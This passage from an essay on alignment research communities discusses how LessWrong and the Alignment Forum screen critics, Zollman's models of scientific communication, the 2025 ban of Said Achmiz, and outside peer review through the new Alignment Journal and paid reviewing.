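The forums' screening also can't explain much of this pattern, since the papers went through conference review. A lack of common subjects doesn't fully explain it either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found several research problems that the two fields share.

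Conference papers also leave out much of the alignment field's own history. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the field's literature, including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 full papers from arXiv, about three posts for every paper. Posts are often shorter, and the balance may have changed since. But an ethics researcher who read only papers at that time would have missed much of the argument, and alignment researchers who read mainly the forum could easily have missed the ethics literature.

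Comparing how the forums treat critics and supporters would give better evidence of refusal. If moderators accepted supportive first posts more often than equally good critical ones, they would be showing a bias that a map of co-authors can't reveal.

### When a group learns more by talking less

Some separation can be useful. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tries the method that looks better to them, shares the results with their neighbours in a network, and updates their beliefs on all the results they have seen. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everybody hears about them, they may all drop it, and then no new results will appear to correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled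 on the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but took longer to do so.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. Two groups each try the new method ten times, and drop it if fewer than half the trials succeed. If they pool their 20 trials, the chance that both drop it is about 13%. If they work separately, each has a 17% chance of dropping it, and the chance that both do is about 3%. Working separately therefore raises the chance that at least one group keeps using the better method from about 87% to 97%.

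With 100 trials each, the pooled groups would make the mistake less than 0.2% of the time. Keeping the groups apart would then prevent almost no errors, and an unlucky group would keep using the worse method until it heard from the other. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model and similarly found that less communication helped mainly on hard problems, where the methods were nearly equal and there was little evidence.

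Many disputes in alignment research are hard in this sense. For example, evidence about whether a training method will stay safe in much more capable systems is scarce and ambiguous, so an early consensus could well be wrong. An error in a proof is different, because one person can find it and everyone else can check it. Holding that person's comment in a queue only lets more people rely on a false result.

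Screening who can take part in a forum, however, creates the wrong kind of separation. Members still talk constantly and see one another's votes, so they can still settle on an answer too early, and they don't hear about any different conclusions that outsiders reach. The two groups in the example benefit from working apart only if they eventually compare results. Zollman's model therefore supports funding several research groups with rival approaches more than it supports screening out critics.

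In 2010 Zollman also showed that stubborn scientists can keep a group from abandoning a promising method when everyone communicates. But if they also hear little from each other, they may disagree for a very long time. A forum whose members are confident and whose critics can't get in risks a similarly long disagreement.

### The case for strict gates and the case against

Criticism achieves little if nobody who could answer it reads it, and experts who leave a noisy site no longer answer criticism there. Judging by the public list, most of the posts that LessWrong rejects seem weak, so admitting them all would make good criticism harder to find. A critic whom LessWrong rejects can still publish on a blog or, with an endorsement, on arXiv.

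The last of these arguments leaves critics free to speak but gives no one in the field a reason to listen. The arguments that people in a bubble miss are usually available elsewhere.

The main argument against strict screening is that moderators judge posts partly by views they share with the forum's regular members. A newcomer who doesn't know the standard reply to an objection and one who knows it but thinks it fails can write similar first posts. The Alignment Forum's refusal of an interpretability researcher may have been an example of this problem. Even if moderators are sincere, outsiders will have more trouble getting in than people who write and think like the regulars.

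The overall error rate could hide this insularity. Suppose 20 good posts arrive in a month, and four of them come from outsiders who challenge a main assumption of the field. If moderators accept 90% of the other 16 but only half of these four, they wrongly reject 18% of good posts overall. The forum would lose half of its good outside criticism, even though the overall rate may seem tolerable. A second moderator could reread any rejected post that disputes a basic assumption, which would take far less time than lowering the bar for everyone.

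### The ban of Said Achmiz

LessWrong's most disputed recent decision about a critic was to ban Said Achmiz, one of its longest-standing users, for three years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned him on 22 August 2025. Achmiz was known for asking authors to define their terms or give examples, and for telling them when the answer didn't satisfy him.

The announcement, Habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), credits Achmiz with doing as much as almost anyone to shape the site's culture, and with helping to keep it from becoming a place where people only praise each other. Habryka objected to how arguments with Achmiz went. He guessed that answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing it, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author, however good the post. Achmiz also maintained that readers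 should presume an author ignorant if the author didn't answer a reasonable request for clarification. The moderators had said authors have no such duty, but most people reading a given thread didn't know that. Habryka added that after three or four replies, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users, which misled authors about what the site's users thought of them.

The moderators had tried milder measures. They had warned Achmiz several times since about 2017, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. They also encouraged authors to ban him from their posts, but he publicly condemned authors who used that power. *Moderation notes re recent Said/Duncan threads*, from the 2023 dispute, describes Achmiz and another user as probably among the five most complained-about people on the site. The team had spent hundreds of hours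 deciding how to moderate the two.

A friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts answered Habryka in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. The friend argues that a forum can make people get their arguments right only if commenters are free to point out errors, including small ones, and accuses Habryka of treating criticism as a punishment and not asking whether Achmiz was correct. In one of Habryka's examples, Benjamin Hoffman had claimed that a post about yeast equipped readers to make cider from apples. Achmiz cited instructions warning that simple methods gave poor results. Habryka presented this as part of a pattern of insinuation and did not discuss whether the objection was sound.

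According to the same reply, letting authors ban Achmiz from their own posts was enough, and Habryka's position is inconsistent. Habryka defends having few checks on the head moderator's power partly by arguing that unhappy users can go elsewhere. But the 2017 plan for relaunching LessWrong was to bring a scattered community back into one conversation, and critics who go elsewhere are no longer part of that conversation.

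Hoffman's account doesn't fully support either side. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman denied that the conflict with Achmiz was a major reason for leaving the site, and suggested that the moderators' clumsy mediation of a different dispute was a better explanation. Yet in a passage that Habryka quotes, Hoffman called Achmiz annoying and said that even the comments a supporter chose as Achmiz's best were nearly all procedural complaints with no sense of proportion.

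The ban is poor evidence that LessWrong excludes outside criticism. Achmiz was an insider, the moderators put up with him for about eight years, and their stated grounds didn't include his opinions about AI. Longino's conditions also support Habryka's view of the duty to reply, since they require the community to respond to criticism over time, not each author to answer each commenter.

But the moderators gave too little weight to whether the criticism was right. If they judge critics mainly by the effect on authors, they may remove someone who finds many real errors. They could have given a random sample of Achmiz's comments, without his name, to a few people who knew the subjects, and asked how many pointed out a real problem. A permanent limit on his comments would also have been worth trying, because Habryka reports that his behaviour seemed to improve for a few months after a temporary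 limit. That would have reduced the burden on authors while leaving readers some of the benefit of his criticism.

Habryka considered recruiting impartial judges for cases like this but decided against it. Good judges would be expensive, and people on committees often do careless work because they have little at stake. Habryka preferred to take personal responsibility and let users argue with the person who made the decision. Banned users can normally publish a defence, but their only further appeal is to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure to replace Habryka.

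For everyday moderation, one responsible person is probably better than a committee. But in this case, Habryka had argued with Achmiz for years, once writing about 40 comments in a single thread, and then judged the dispute. Entrenched leaders on some wikis have had the same advantage over their critics. Bans that remove a prominent critic are rare, so having an outsider review them would add little work.

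### Bringing in outside reviewers

Peer review can put alignment research in front of people who have no stake in a forum's opinion of it. AAAI, one of the large AI conferences, set up a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting, according to a call for papers quoted in Language Log's *Alignment*. Reviewers from the wider AI field may raise objections that forum regulars have stopped noticing. But reviewers who don't know the alignment literature may also miss errors that a regular would catch.

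Organisers within the field have tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a public summary of the reviewers' discussion. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026) puts the total at about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. Authors and reviewers rarely fought over the summaries, though the organisers had expected them to. The trial shows that the arrangement is workable, but not that payment improved the reviews, because there was no group of unpaid reviewers for comparison.

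The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the same circle, announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. Editors choose the reviewers, with help from an LLM that suggests candidates. Authors can propose reviewers, but editors will typically invite at most one of those proposed. Any researcher can also volunteer to review a paper from the journal's public list, and the editors then assess the volunteer's expertise. This gives knowledgeable outsiders a way to criticise alignment research without first building karma.

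The journal still has to find enough expert reviewers. Soon after the launch, its homepage listed four papers that needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One paper, on the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, had two of its three reviewers, and two others had none. This may improve, since the journal had only just opened, but even paid review depends on a small number of experts having time to do it.

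The journal has a more independent appeals process than LessWrong does. Its full board of senior editors considers appeals, and a member of the separate advisory board can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors, according to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* (2026). But the journal's initial money came mainly from AI safety funders, so it is more independent of the forums than of the field.

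The journal will also do little at first to connect safety with ethics. It welcomes moral philosophy, but its editors choose topics partly by their own expertise, so for now they are unlikely to review papers on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, might cover some of that work. In April 2026 it was asking its team and others whether to cover AI safety and governance, and had received eight responses.

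Another option is to invite critics directly. In 2022 the EA Forum hosted a contest with cash prizes for criticism of effective altruism. Prizes encourage people to write criticism they would otherwise keep to themselves. But when a community's own members choose the winners, they may favour objections they already half accept, and no one has to change their mind in response to a winning entry.

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with review panels drawn from both safety and ethics. The Alignment Journal could try this on a small scale by reserving one reviewer's place on some papers for a qualified person from outside the field. At the journal's planned rates, 20 such reviews would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The public summary could include that reviewer's main objection and the author's answer, so readers could judge whether the author had dealt with it.
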